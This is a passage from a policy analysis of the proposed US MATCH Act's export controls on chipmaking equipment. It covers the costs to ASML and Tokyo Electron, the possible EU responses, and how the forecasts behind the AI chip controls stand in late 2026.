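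ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing technology. If he is right, the bill would work against its own purpose, so its sponsors should take this objection the most seriously. A Chinese factory that can no longer get a Dutch machine repaired has a strong reason to help a Chinese supplier improve its own. But China was already trying to replace foreign machines, and lithography machines are much harder to replace than etching machines. The bill would also bar allied companies from supplying parts to Chinese toolmakers, which should slow them down. Dassen's argument is therefore strongest for simpler tools and over the long run.

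The Senate text includes a test of whether a control is still useful. It would normally exempt a type of machine if Chinese companies can make it well enough to satisfy an advanced chipmaker outside China, and in large enough volumes to meet 75 percent of demand in China and the other restricted countries. But officials would judge this by conditions on the day the bill became law, and the bill would cover immersion machines regardless of the result.

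### Japan's position under the bill

Japan would face the same deadline as the Netherlands, and the bill would affect more of its industry. Eastland names Tokyo Electron and ASML as companies whose sales to China the bill would further restrict. Nikon, like ASML, makes immersion machines. Tokyo Electron sells etching equipment, so it stood to gain when the House committee dropped the blanket ban on cryogenic tools.

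Japan's 2023 control list already covers much of the equipment, so the difficulty is in how Japan applies it. To satisfy the House text, the government would have to refuse export licences for China by default and restrict named Chinese factories. It would then find it hard to maintain that its controls aren't aimed at any particular country.

### The sale of American AI chips to China

The United States has sometimes been less strict about its own companies' products than the MATCH Act would require allies to be about theirs. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. US officials could approve sales of that chip even though the act would require Dutch officials to block the sale of an immersion machine that might take years to yield a comparable one. An ally could reasonably ask why it may not also decide case by case.

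Stricter rules for machines than for chips are consistent with trying to slow China's industry, because a chip provides a fixed amount of computing power, while a lithography machine can help make chips for many years and its owner can learn from it. This does not fully answer the complaint about who bears the cost, however, because Nvidia would gain from the exception for chips and ASML would lose from the rule for machines.

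Nvidia said in November that it was no longer selling the licensed H200 chips, and it has told investors to expect no revenue from China, according to Eastland. It still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips sold to the region in the three months to October. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the bills that would join the MATCH Act in the defence package, would block sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The H200 is a generation older, so BIS could apparently still license it if Nvidia resumed sales.

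Another bill in the package, the Chip Security Act, would affect allies as buyers of chips. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad, including those in European and Asian data centres. Nvidia has already announced that it will require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software, which can support US government audits.

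### What Europe could do

The EU has not said how it would respond if the bill became law. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said his European colleagues agreed that a joint response was important but saw no need to describe it yet. France's trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said the EU would "have a response" if companies like ASML suffered, according to the Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) describes preparations in Brussels.

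One option is the Blocking Statute, a regulation that the EU adopted in 1996 against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. European companies may not comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex, and European courts may not enforce foreign judgments based on them. A company that loses money because of a listed law can sue in Europe to recover its losses from whoever caused them. If refusing to comply would seriously harm a company or the EU, the company can ask the European Commission for permission to obey the law. The Commission could add the MATCH Act to the annex unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments objected.

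If ASML obeyed the American controls, it could face penalties in the Netherlands under the statute. If it ignored them, it could face penalties in the United States, where it has factories, staff and major customers. The statute also could not protect ASML's supply of parts, because American officials could stop the light sources from leaving San Diego, where a European regulation has no force. ASML also needs such parts for machines it sells outside China.

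The statute also doesn't require companies to trade. A company can leave a market for commercial reasons, although the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that the company may have to prove those reasons if the evidence suggests it was obeying a listed law. The EU added the reimposed US sanctions on Iran to the statute's list in 2018, but most large European companies left Iran anyway because the American market mattered more to them. ASML would probably make the same choice.

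There is also a political problem, because the EU wanted trade with Iran to continue, whereas on chips Šefčovič says it shares the American aim of keeping advanced technology from being misused. The Dutch government restricts many of the same machines. The statute would not override Dutch licences, so it would protect only the sales and repairs that the Dutch government still permits.

Europe could instead retaliate through the Anti-Coercion Instrument, the law that the Netherlands might have invoked in 2024. It allows tariffs and other trade restrictions against a country that uses economic pressure to change EU policy. This would put the burden on American exporters and spare ASML from defying Washington. But using it requires a broad majority of member states, and some have other trade interests to protect. The EU is still trying to secure the 15 percent ceiling on American tariffs that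 it negotiated in 2025, and about €22 billion of its exports face higher rates. At the meeting on 30 November, France also hoped for an exemption for champagne.

Greer told the ministers that the bill came from Congress but agreed to continue the discussion. Sjoerdsma replied, in effect, that the administration could still choose not to carry it out. That would be difficult, because the Commerce Department "shall" impose the controls under the April texts if allies do not match them. The administration has more freedom in deciding whether allies have matched them. For example, the Dutch could offer a formal licence requirement for servicing at the restricted factories and ask Washington in return to recognise Dutch controls as equivalent.

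## What the controls have cost allied companies

The Netherlands and Japan began restricting a wide range of chipmaking machines in 2023, and their companies' sales to China rose. Chinese buyers accounted for about 15 percent of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40 percent in 2024, according to Hindustan Times. China has fallen back to about a fifth of ASML's business in 2026, but the company is having a record year, so its accounts show growth rather than a cost from the controls.

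### Why sales rose after the controls began

CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* gives stockpiling as the most likely reason for the surge. A chipmaker that expects to lose access to a machine next year has a reason to buy it now, even if the building for it isn't finished. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM International, another Dutch toolmaker, told investors that Chinese customers would probably soon buy less because they were struggling to "digest" the machines they had. CSIS infers that many of those machines were still waiting to be installed. A Lam Research executive described similar stockpiling a month later. By one estimate cited in Hindustan Times, Chinese factories have more than doubled their stock of DUV machines since the end of 2023, to at least 340.

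Stockpiling inflates sales figures at first and depresses them later. Suppose a Chinese factory would have bought ten machines a year for four years but, fearing a ban, buys twenty a year for two years and then stops. The toolmaker sells forty machines either way, but someone who saw only the first two years would conclude that the controls had helped it, and someone who saw only the last two would conclude that they had badly hurt it.

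Some of the surge had other causes. Caixin Global's *ASML expects China revenue drop following backlog fueled surge* (2026) attributes it to old orders. ASML had a backlog of several years because it could not build machines fast enough, as van der Veere (2024) points out in *The Netherlands and South Korea*. China was also building many factories for older chips, and CSIS thinks China would probably have built them whatever the United States did.

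### ASML's sales to China from 2022 to 2026

Published figures for ASML's Chinese business often mix China's share of machine sales with its share of total sales, which include servicing and upgrades. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), for example, applies a 33 percent share of machine sales to ASML's whole revenue for 2025, which overstates the Chinese business by about €1.3 billion. Van der Veere gives €22.4 billion for Dutch exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2022. That cannot be right, since ASML's machine sales worldwide were €21.9 billion in 2023.

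The table converts the shares into money using worldwide sales from ASML's *Financial statements US GAAP Q4 2024* and the *Financial performance* chapter of its 2025 annual report. The shares of machine sales for 2024 and 2025 come from ICT Business' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026*. For shares of total sales, Caixin Global gives 36 percent in 2024 and AllMind AI's *What is MATCH Act and what it means for ASML?* estimates 29 percent in 2025. Caixin Global's 2023 figure could be a share of either machine sales or total sales.

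| Year | China's share of machine sales | China's share of total sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 15 percent | |
| 2023 | 29 percent (€6.4 billion), if the figure refers to machines | 29 percent (€8.0 billion), if it refers to total sales |
| 2024 | 41 percent (€8.9 billion) | 36 percent (€10.2 billion) |
| 2025 | 33 percent (€8.1 billion) | About 29 percent (€9.5 billion) |
| 2026 | 14 percent in the second quarter, 23 percent in the third | About 20 percent (€8.8 billion to €9.0 billion), forecast |

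China's share of ASML's total sales has fallen by almost a third since 2025, but the value of sales to China has fallen by only about 6 percent. In October 2025 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, predicted that sales to China would "decline significantly" in 2026 (Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML says China sales to dip ‘signficantly’ in 2026* (2025)). So far those sales have mostly held up, while customers elsewhere have bought far more as they rush to build factories for AI chips.

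ASML had expected the fall even earlier. In December 2024 it forecast that China would make up about 20 percent of its total sales in 2025, but the actual share was nearly 30 percent. The company's forecasts of its Chinese business, including those about the effects of new laws, therefore deserve some caution.

ASML's sales to China rose by 109 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China*. Chinese customers may be stockpiling again before the MATCH Act, though sales were still lower than a year earlier. China's share of machine revenue in the third quarter was 23 percent, or about €1.9 billion, calculated from the total in Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*. A year earlier, its share was 42 percent of a smaller total, according to heise online's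 *Lithography systems*, or about €2.3 billion.

Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, attributes the orders to "intrinsic demand" from new Chinese factories for memory and ordinary logic chips (Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’*). He has an interest in calling the demand lasting, but the slump ASML's managers predicted in 2024 has still not come, which gives his explanation some support.

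CSIS found that up to 2024, sales to China also grew faster than sales elsewhere at two Japanese companies, the toolmaker Tokyo Electron and the chip-testing equipment maker Advantest. In 2026 Tokyo Electron still depends more on China than ASML does, according to Hindustan Times, which reports that China accounted for 19 percent of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of the year.

### What the companies would have sold without the controls

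The cost of a control to a company is the difference between what it sold and what it would have sold without the control. CSIS does not estimate that difference, but it argues that demand for machines depends on demand for chips. If a Chinese company cannot buy the machines for advanced chips, a factory in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States will buy them and make the chips instead. On this view, the controls changed which machines China bought and where the advanced ones went, but did not greatly change how many machines the world bought.

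ASML told its investors much the same in July 2024, when Dassen said its forecasts had no specific Chinese element because they started from the number of silicon wafers the world would need. ASML kept its 2030 sales forecast after the American rules of December 2024 for the same reason. In January 2023, a Citi analyst told Fortune (2023) that a ban on the best DUV machines would not meaningfully change ASML's long-term growth.

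Sales since then are consistent with this. ASML's revenue was €27.6 billion in 2023, and it expects €44 billion to €45 billion in 2026. The AI boom would have raised sales with or without the controls, so growth alone doesn't prove that they cost little. Better evidence is that ASML cannot build enough EUV machines to meet demand. It sold 48 in 2025 and is nearly sold out for 2027, so machines that Chinese companies may not buy go to other customers. As long as the shortage lasts, the EUV control, which is the oldest and strictest, costs ASML very little.

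The argument is weaker for ordinary machines. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics. CSIS notes that chipmakers elsewhere are wary of investing in older types of chip because they fear Chinese overcapacity. If ASML could no longer sell China the machines for these chips, other countries might eventually build factories to make the chips, but probably not soon.

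It also fails where a Chinese toolmaker takes the order. Chinese companies supplied 9.6 percent of the equipment that factories in China bought in 2023, by CSIS's count, while the brokerage Bernstein put the figure at 15 percent. Bernstein now estimates that their share has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. With Deutsche Bank's figure of $28 billion for the Chinese market, the sales that moved to local companies come to roughly

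(25% − 10%) × $28 billion = $4.2 billion a year

The controls probably caused only part of this shift, because China set targets in 2015 for replacing foreign equipment and was subsidising its toolmakers well before 2022. The loss also falls on all foreign toolmakers, including American ones. ASML's share is probably small, since Chinese companies are furthest behind in lithography.

### ASML under a full ban

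The MATCH Act would reach the ordinary machines too. A simple upper limit on what it could cost ASML is the loss of every sale and every service contract in China. That is stricter than the bill, which leaves some older types of machine legal for ordinary factories and, in its latest form, allows servicing with a licence. With ASML's 2026 sales at the middle of its forecast, the Chinese business is worth

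€44.5 billion × 20% = €8.9 billion

AllMind AI reports a lower estimate from Bank of America, which calculated that a ban on immersion machines and services would cut ASML's revenue by 14 to 15 percent and its operating profit by 16 to 17 percent. Based on 2026 sales, the lost revenue would be €6.2 billion to €6.7 billion. IO+ credits the same percentages to Dassen, apparently by mistake.

But the bank seems to have started from 2025, when China made up 29 percent of sales, so the ban it assumed would remove about half of the Chinese business. Half of the 2026 figure is about €4.5 billion, or 10 percent of sales. JPMorgan similarly estimated that the law could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by about 10 percent (Nieuws.nl's *Analisten*). In JPMorgan's worst case, ASML would lose half its revenue from maintaining advanced machines in China and about a third of Chinese demand for advanced equipment.

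Bank of America's figure is a gross one, meaning that it leaves out any machines ASML could sell to someone else. To include them, the Chinese business has to be split. In 2025 the difference between ASML's total sales to China and its machine sales there was about €1.4 billion, which is roughly what it earned from servicing and upgrades. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives a similar range of $1 billion to $1.5 billion for service revenue. If servicing is worth the same in 2026, machines account for the other €7.5 billion. ASML cannot sell the repair of a machine in Shanghai to a customer in Taiwan, so the whole of the service revenue is lost:

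loss = €1.4 billion + (€7.5 billion × share of machines with no other buyer)

| Share of the machines that other customers buy | Lost sales per year | Share of 2026 sales |
|---|---|---|
| All | €1.4 billion | 3 percent |
| Three-quarters | €3.3 billion | 7 percent |
| Half | €5.2 billion | 12 percent |
| A quarter | €7.0 billion | 16 percent |
| None | €8.9 billion | 20 percent |

ASML plans to raise its capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and again in 2028, but still expects to fall short of demand in both years, according to CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply*. *ASML Aktie*, an article on the German investment site Aktiencheck, suggests that ASML could offer the freed delivery slots to other customers.

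This works less well than it sounds, because China buys DUV machines and the worst shortage is of EUV machines. Sterling, in *ASML examining ways it can make more than 110 EUV tools*, reports from a JPMorgan note that the bottleneck is how fast ASML can assemble EUV machines. A chipmaker waiting for one cannot use an immersion DUV machine instead. New advanced factories need both kinds, so they would take some of the machines meant for China. But ASML described demand for ordinary chips outside China as weak in 2025, and China buys most of its machines to make those chips.

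Half is therefore a reasonable guess for 2027 and 2028, which puts the loss from a full ban at about €5 billion a year. In April, before this year's sales forecasts rose so much, analysts expected sales elsewhere to make up for only part of the loss. Parameter reports that JPMorgan expected earnings per share to fall by up to 10 percent, while an analyst at Degroof Petercam expected revenue to fall by a single-digit percentage.

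Investors do not seem to expect a disaster either. ASML's shares fell about 6 percent on one day in late November, when worries about the bill coincided with a sell-off in chip equipment companies. On 3 December, when the bill was close to being included in the defence act, they rose more than 3 percent and stood about 35 percent higher than at the start of the year (*ASML Aktie* (2026)). The price also reflects the AI boom, so it gives little indication of exactly how large a loss investors expect.

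The calculation does not include possible claims against ASML in China. Under Chinese decrees issued in 2026, a foreign company that abandons a contract because of another country's sanctions risks severe punishment. If ASML stopped servicing machines it had promised to maintain, it could face such claims on top of the lost revenue.

### What changes when demand falls

ASML's sales in 2023 and 2024 give an idea of what a ban would cost in a weaker market. Its machine sales were just under €22 billion in both years. Sales outside China fell by between 8 and 18 percent, depending on how one reads Caixin Global's figure for 2023, and Chinese orders made up the difference.

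Had a full ban been in force in 2024, ASML would have lost €10.2 billion of sales, or 36 percent of its revenue, at a time when other customers were cutting back. At its average gross margin that year (the share of revenue left after the cost of making the product), the lost profit would have been

€10.2 billion × 51.3% = €5.2 billion

ASML's operating profit in 2024 was €9.0 billion, so the company would have stayed profitable, but its profit would have fallen by more than half unless it cut other costs.

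The company's own scenarios for 2030 support this. ASML expects to sell €11 billion of non-EUV equipment worldwide in the low scenario and €15 billion in the high one. China currently buys €7.5 billion, about two-thirds of the lower figure. Other customers could not absorb that many extra machines, so the loss would be close to the full value of whatever China had wanted to buy. Total sales in the low scenario would still be €44 billion, about what ASML expects to sell this year.

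The MATCH Act may cost more than it now appears to. Congress is considering it during a shortage, when ASML can replace a good part of its Chinese business, but under either chamber's version the law could still be in force after the shortage ends.

### Research budgets, tax and suppliers

Hindustan Times argues that Chinese sales help pay for the research that keeps Western toolmakers ahead of their Chinese rivals. ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025, or 14.4 percent of its sales. If it kept that ratio after losing €5.2 billion of sales, its research budget would shrink by about €750 million.

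ASML would not have to keep the ratio. In 2025 it returned €8.5 billion to shareholders through dividends and share purchases, nearly twice what it spent on research. At its 2025 gross margin, €5.2 billion of lost sales would mean about €2.7 billion of lost profit, all of which ASML could cover by paying shareholders less. Cutting research would be a choice by ASML's managers, and probably a poor one, because the company's position depends on its technical lead. The argument that lost sales would reduce research is stronger for toolmakers with smaller profits and closer rivals.

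The Dutch treasury would lose some revenue. In its 2025 tax report, ASML reported paying €1,153 million in income tax in the Netherlands. If that fell by the same percentage as Bank of America's estimate for operating profit, the treasury would lose about €190 million a year, not counting any effect on wages or other companies. That would matter in a budget debate, but it would not be a disaster for the Dutch economy.

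Suppliers have less protection than ASML, because they don't decide who gets the next machine. ASML (2023) bought from 5,126 suppliers in 2023, of which 1,638 were Dutch, and spent €15.5 billion with them. About 69 percent of the money went on parts and services for its products:

€15.5 billion × 69% ÷ €27.6 billion of sales ≈ 0.39

Each euro of lost sales would therefore cost these suppliers roughly 39 cents, or about €2 billion a year in the middle case above. ASML says a relatively large part of the spending by its main site in Veldhoven goes to the German lens maker Zeiss, but the supplier table in its annual report gives no amount. Zeiss also makes the mirrors for EUV machines, so it gains when ASML builds more of those. A small Dutch company that makes one part for immersion machines would have no such gain to offset its lost sales.

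### Do allied or American companies bear more?

The controls on AI chips have probably caused larger direct losses for American companies than for allied ones, because American companies design most of the restricted products. Samsung's lasting loss from the limits on high-bandwidth memory was probably small.

American equipment makers have faced stricter rules than their Dutch and Japanese rivals since October 2022, but the sales figures do not show a clear disadvantage. CSIS found that Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together grew faster in China than in the rest of the world in every year from 2016 to 2024, as did ASML and the two Japanese companies it examined. Stockpiling helped all of them, so the American companies might have gained even more under equal rules.

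American workers may have lost more than American shareholders. CSIS compared Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research's equipment sales to China with US exports of such equipment to China. In 2016 the sales were 1.1 times the exports, so nearly everything China bought from these companies came from the United States. By 2024 the ratio was 3.1. The companies had moved production abroad, at first largely to avoid rules that applied only to goods leaving the United States. KLA and Applied Materials are expanding in Singapore, and Lam Research's largest factory is in Malaysia. US partners therefore gained some of what the United States lost, including Singapore and Malaysia, which now need licences for AI chips.

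The MATCH Act would shift more of the burden to the allies. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* identifies ASML and the Japanese lithography companies Nikon and Canon as the act's main targets. No American company makes immersion lithography machines, so the act's ban on selling them to any Chinese buyer would cost American toolmakers nothing directly. American toolmakers could gain from the act's controls on particular Chinese factories, which would stop Tokyo Electron from making sales there that American companies cannot make. But they would lose sales in China if customers without lithography machines stopped ordering the equipment used with them.

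Tokyo Electron may stand to lose more than ASML relative to its size. It depends more on China, and Chinese suppliers are stronger in etching and deposition than in lithography. It also competes with American companies in etching and deposition, while ASML's only competitor in immersion machines is Nikon. If Tokyo Electron loses a Chinese customer, it has to take sales from Applied Materials or Lam Research elsewhere.

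Americans would also bear some of ASML's losses. About 21 percent of its research staff work in the United States, and American suppliers received 94 percent of what its San Diego plant spent on purchases in 2023.

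## The forecasts behind the controls and how they stand in December 2026

American officials and their supporters defended the controls partly with predictions. Four of these are often treated as one, though a person can accept one and reject the rest. They are that AI would be decisive militarily or economically within years, that computing power would determine who had such AI, that China could not replace foreign chips and machines in that time, and that allies would cooperate at a bearable cost.

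The prediction about Chinese chips and machines has held up best so far. The one on computing power was right about America's lead in chips, but the lead in AI that came with it is smaller than supporters of the controls hoped. Allies have cooperated less than Washington wanted, but they have cooperated, and at a bearable cost. It is too early to judge the predictions about timing, but progress in 2026 has made the early dates look far more reasonable than they did at first.

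### Military grounds and AI grounds

Three weeks before the chip rules of October 2022, national security adviser Jake Sullivan explained the thinking behind them in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022). The United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in key technologies. Sullivan said this was no longer enough, and that the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. He expected computing, biotechnology and clean energy to matter most "over the coming decade". He listed AI as one of several computing technologies and gave no date for powerful AI.

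The official reasons for the 2022 rules were military. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, recalls in a late 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, that officials justified the chip controls by citing nuclear weapons and code-breaking. He said the controls "don't need AGI assumptions". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The stated reasons for the BIS rule of December 2024 don't depend on AGI arriving early either.

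Sullivan said sanctions had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment, and he offered this as proof that controls work. But it also weakens the military argument for controlling advanced chips, because it shows that an army can build some weapons with ordinary chips that those controls don't cover.

Some officials expected much more from AI than the official reasons for the controls required. In March 2025 Buchanan told the journalist Ezra Klein that the Biden administration had been "building a foundation for something that was coming" and that would arrive after it left office (*The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*). Klein put the arrival two to three years away. An official can consistently believe that AGI is near and defend a rule for reasons that would hold even if it were not.

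The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 is harder to defend by pointing to code-breaking and weapons simulation, because those uses do not explain its company limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security based those limits on the expected growth of AI training clusters.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there had been very little agreement on the goal of the controls. This makes their record hard to judge. If a Chinese AI model trails American ones by six months, the controls could be a success to someone who wanted to deny China weapons but a disappointment to someone who wanted a commanding lead.

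### When powerful AI would arrive

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the most specific date. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, he expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things", most likely in 2026 or 2027. His company had a commercial interest in the controls, but his forecast can be checked.

The forecast looks accurate in mathematics. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* adds that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

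AI is also speeding up AI research. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that much of the acceleration came from AI itself. METR's estimate has a wide range, from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

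METR warned that the speed-up might be limited to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. This category includes proofs but excludes much other work. Mowshowitz, who expects very fast progress, still calls AI remarkably bad at writing. Amodei's forecast of "almost all things" has therefore not come true yet, though it has another year to run.

Forecasters still disagree widely about how fast AI will advance. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who earlier in 2026 had put superintelligence most of a decade away, wrote in November that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate that Patel published later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. Depending on which forecast is right, the controls would have to work for four years or for fourteen.

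Knowing when the technology will arrive is not enough to know when it will become decisive. Buchanan gives the example of the tank, which Britain and France invented in the First World War and Germany used to overrun Europe in the Second. He thinks a lead in computing power mainly helps a country build the best models. Its armed forces and intelligence agencies still have to put them to use, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not evidence of whether they will.

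### Whether computing power decides who leads

This forecast rests on scaling laws, the finding that AI models get steadily better as developers use more computation to train them. In Amodei's illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 percent of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. Buchanan argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020 that Washington should worry about computing power instead of data. Amodei took the argument furthest, writing that if China could get "millions of chips", it would have the most powerful AI too, and that if it could not, the United States and its allies would have that AI to themselves, at least for a time.

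America has a large lead in computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

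Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and forecasts 141,000 by early 2028, an increase of about 74 percent in a little over a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide doubles every nine months, so it would roughly triple over the same period. Electricity is not holding Huawei back. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains that Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient, so a Chinese site with the same power supply as an American one would do only 40 percent of the computing.

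The US lead in AI itself is much smaller. *United States vs China* (Heffernan 2026) summarises a study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which found that the United States had about 16 times as much computing power for training but that Chinese models were only about six and a half months behind. The institute estimates that a 16-fold advantage should give a lead of about 13 months. Chinese companies make up half of that through distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

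Sixteen is four times four. If each fourfold increase in computing power buys the same amount of time, it buys six and a half months, so distillation has helped Chinese companies about as much as quadrupling their computing power would have. No restriction on lithography machines can prevent it. (China rejects the accusation that its companies distil American models maliciously.)

Other comparisons differ more in wording than in substance. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the G7 and its partners as dominant in semiconductors but at parity with China in AI models. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China is always months behind on general benchmarks. A gap of a few months may well count as parity for a company choosing a chatbot. It could matter more in hacking, where Epoch found that the best downloadable models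 trail the closed ones by six to seven months.

Two statements from Anthropic on 4 December 2026 complicate the forecast further. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to better algorithms, but still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*).

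Suppose a training run achieves 40 percent of the H100's 989.5 trillion operations per second, and that Horinger's chips perform as well as their H100 equivalents. The site would then complete 10^26 operations in

10^26 ÷ (81,000 × 989.5 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 3.1 million seconds

or about 36 days. On paper, then, a single Huawei site can manage a training run as large as those behind most of this year's Claude models. In practice it would take longer, because Huawei's software is less mature, and a Chinese developer might need more operations, since Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer chips in Inner Mongolia but, as TechNode (2026) reports, it wants them for running models and has no current plans to train on them.

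The calculation gives some support to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who claimed in April 2026 that China already had enough computing power to build frontier AI. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replied that most of the chips China makes are meant for cars and washing machines and cannot train AI models. This refutes Huang's reasoning, but China may still have enough computing power for a single frontier training run.

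A developer also needs chips for experiments, for serving customers and, increasingly, for running the AI that does its research. METR confidently ruled out growth in training computation as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. If the cause is AI systems doing research, a country with seven times the computing power can run many more of them. Computing power may therefore become more decisive, for a reason that early statements of the forecast did not emphasise.

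The diffusion rule's version of the forecast has held up less well. Most of this year's Claude models would have fallen below its threshold of 10^26 operations. By the same arithmetic, a company could have installed 40,000 H100s at the start of 2025 and trained one in about ten weeks. The rule assumed that frontier models would need ever larger clusters, but at least one leading developer often did not need them.

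The two worlds Amodei described have not appeared either. China has computing power equivalent to millions of H100s. ChinaTalk put it at 2.5 to 2.8 million in the spring, and the Institute for Progress counts 4.6 million, including what Chinese companies rent abroad (ServerNews, a Russian technology site). But that computing power is divided among many competing companies, and their models are still behind US models.

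Some critics expected the controls to backfire. In January 2025, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argued that they might be accelerating China's progress, because scarcity pushed engineers to use chips more efficiently. Amodei answered that DeepSeek's savings were on trend, since the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year for everyone. Chinese models still trail, but this is only weak evidence against the critics, because nobody knows how well Chinese companies would have done with all the chips they wanted.

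### Whether China could replace foreign chips and machines

Amodei also wrote in January 2025 that China's own chips would not compete with American ones "any time soon". Tarun Chhabra, who worked on the controls in the Biden White House and later joined Anthropic, has called hardware America's advantage "for the next several years" (ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*). The forecast for chipmaking machines was CSIS's guess that they would take China decades without Dutch or Japanese help.

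On chips, the forecast has held. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's are much stronger, so in H100 equivalents the comparison is 880,000 to 23 million:

0.88 ÷ 23 ≈ 3.8%

Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* overstates the gap when it claims that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. By Epoch's figures, a thirteenfold increase would reach half of what Nvidia makes this year, and Nvidia's output, though growing fast, is not growing fast enough to raise that to a hundredfold by 2027.

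High-bandwidth memory is the tightest limit. Epoch estimates that about 510,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year depend on foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled in, and the stockpile is running out. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. So this forecast has come true partly because of the controls themselves, including one on memory that BIS adopted only in December 2024. Buchanan now thinks the administration should have acted on memory sooner.

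SMIC's manufacturing is also wasteful. In *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, Heffernan cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security that only 26 percent of the chips SMIC makes on its 7-nanometre process work, compared with 90 percent at TSMC. SMIC would therefore need about three and a half times as many wafers as TSMC to make the same number of working chips of the same size.

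Huawei has responded by making the pieces of silicon smaller, since a smaller piece is less likely to contain a defect. It went from about 665 square millimetres in its previous chip to about 400 in the Ascend 950. Suppose SMIC's 26 percent applied to the larger size. If defects are spread evenly, the share of working pieces at the smaller size would be

0.26^(400 ÷ 665) ≈ 0.44

That is a big improvement, but each piece has less room for circuits.

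Chinese companies now supply over a quarter of their home market for chipmaking equipment. CSIS's forecast of "decades" looks too long for etching and deposition machines, but it may yet prove right for lithography. The Shanghai company SMEE announced an immersion lithography machine for 28-nanometre chips in 2023, but Heffernan reports that no factory has ever used it. Epoch does not expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

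China has made up much of the shortfall with foreign chips. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s through 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of China's total computing power. At $25,000 per H100, the median comes to $16.5 billion. The true sum may be smaller, because newer chips cost less for the same computing power, but Amodei had thought that even $10 billion of such trade would be hard to hide, and he probably underestimated the smugglers. China still needs foreign chips, and the Institute for Progress expects American designs to supply about 65 percent of the computing power available to it in 2027.

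How long this lasts matters as much as how things stand today. Epoch's estimates stop around 2030, which is long enough if Patel is right about AI. If Erdil is right, Chinese companies have another ten years to build a lithography machine, and no one can be very confident that they will fail.

### Whether allies would go along at a bearable cost

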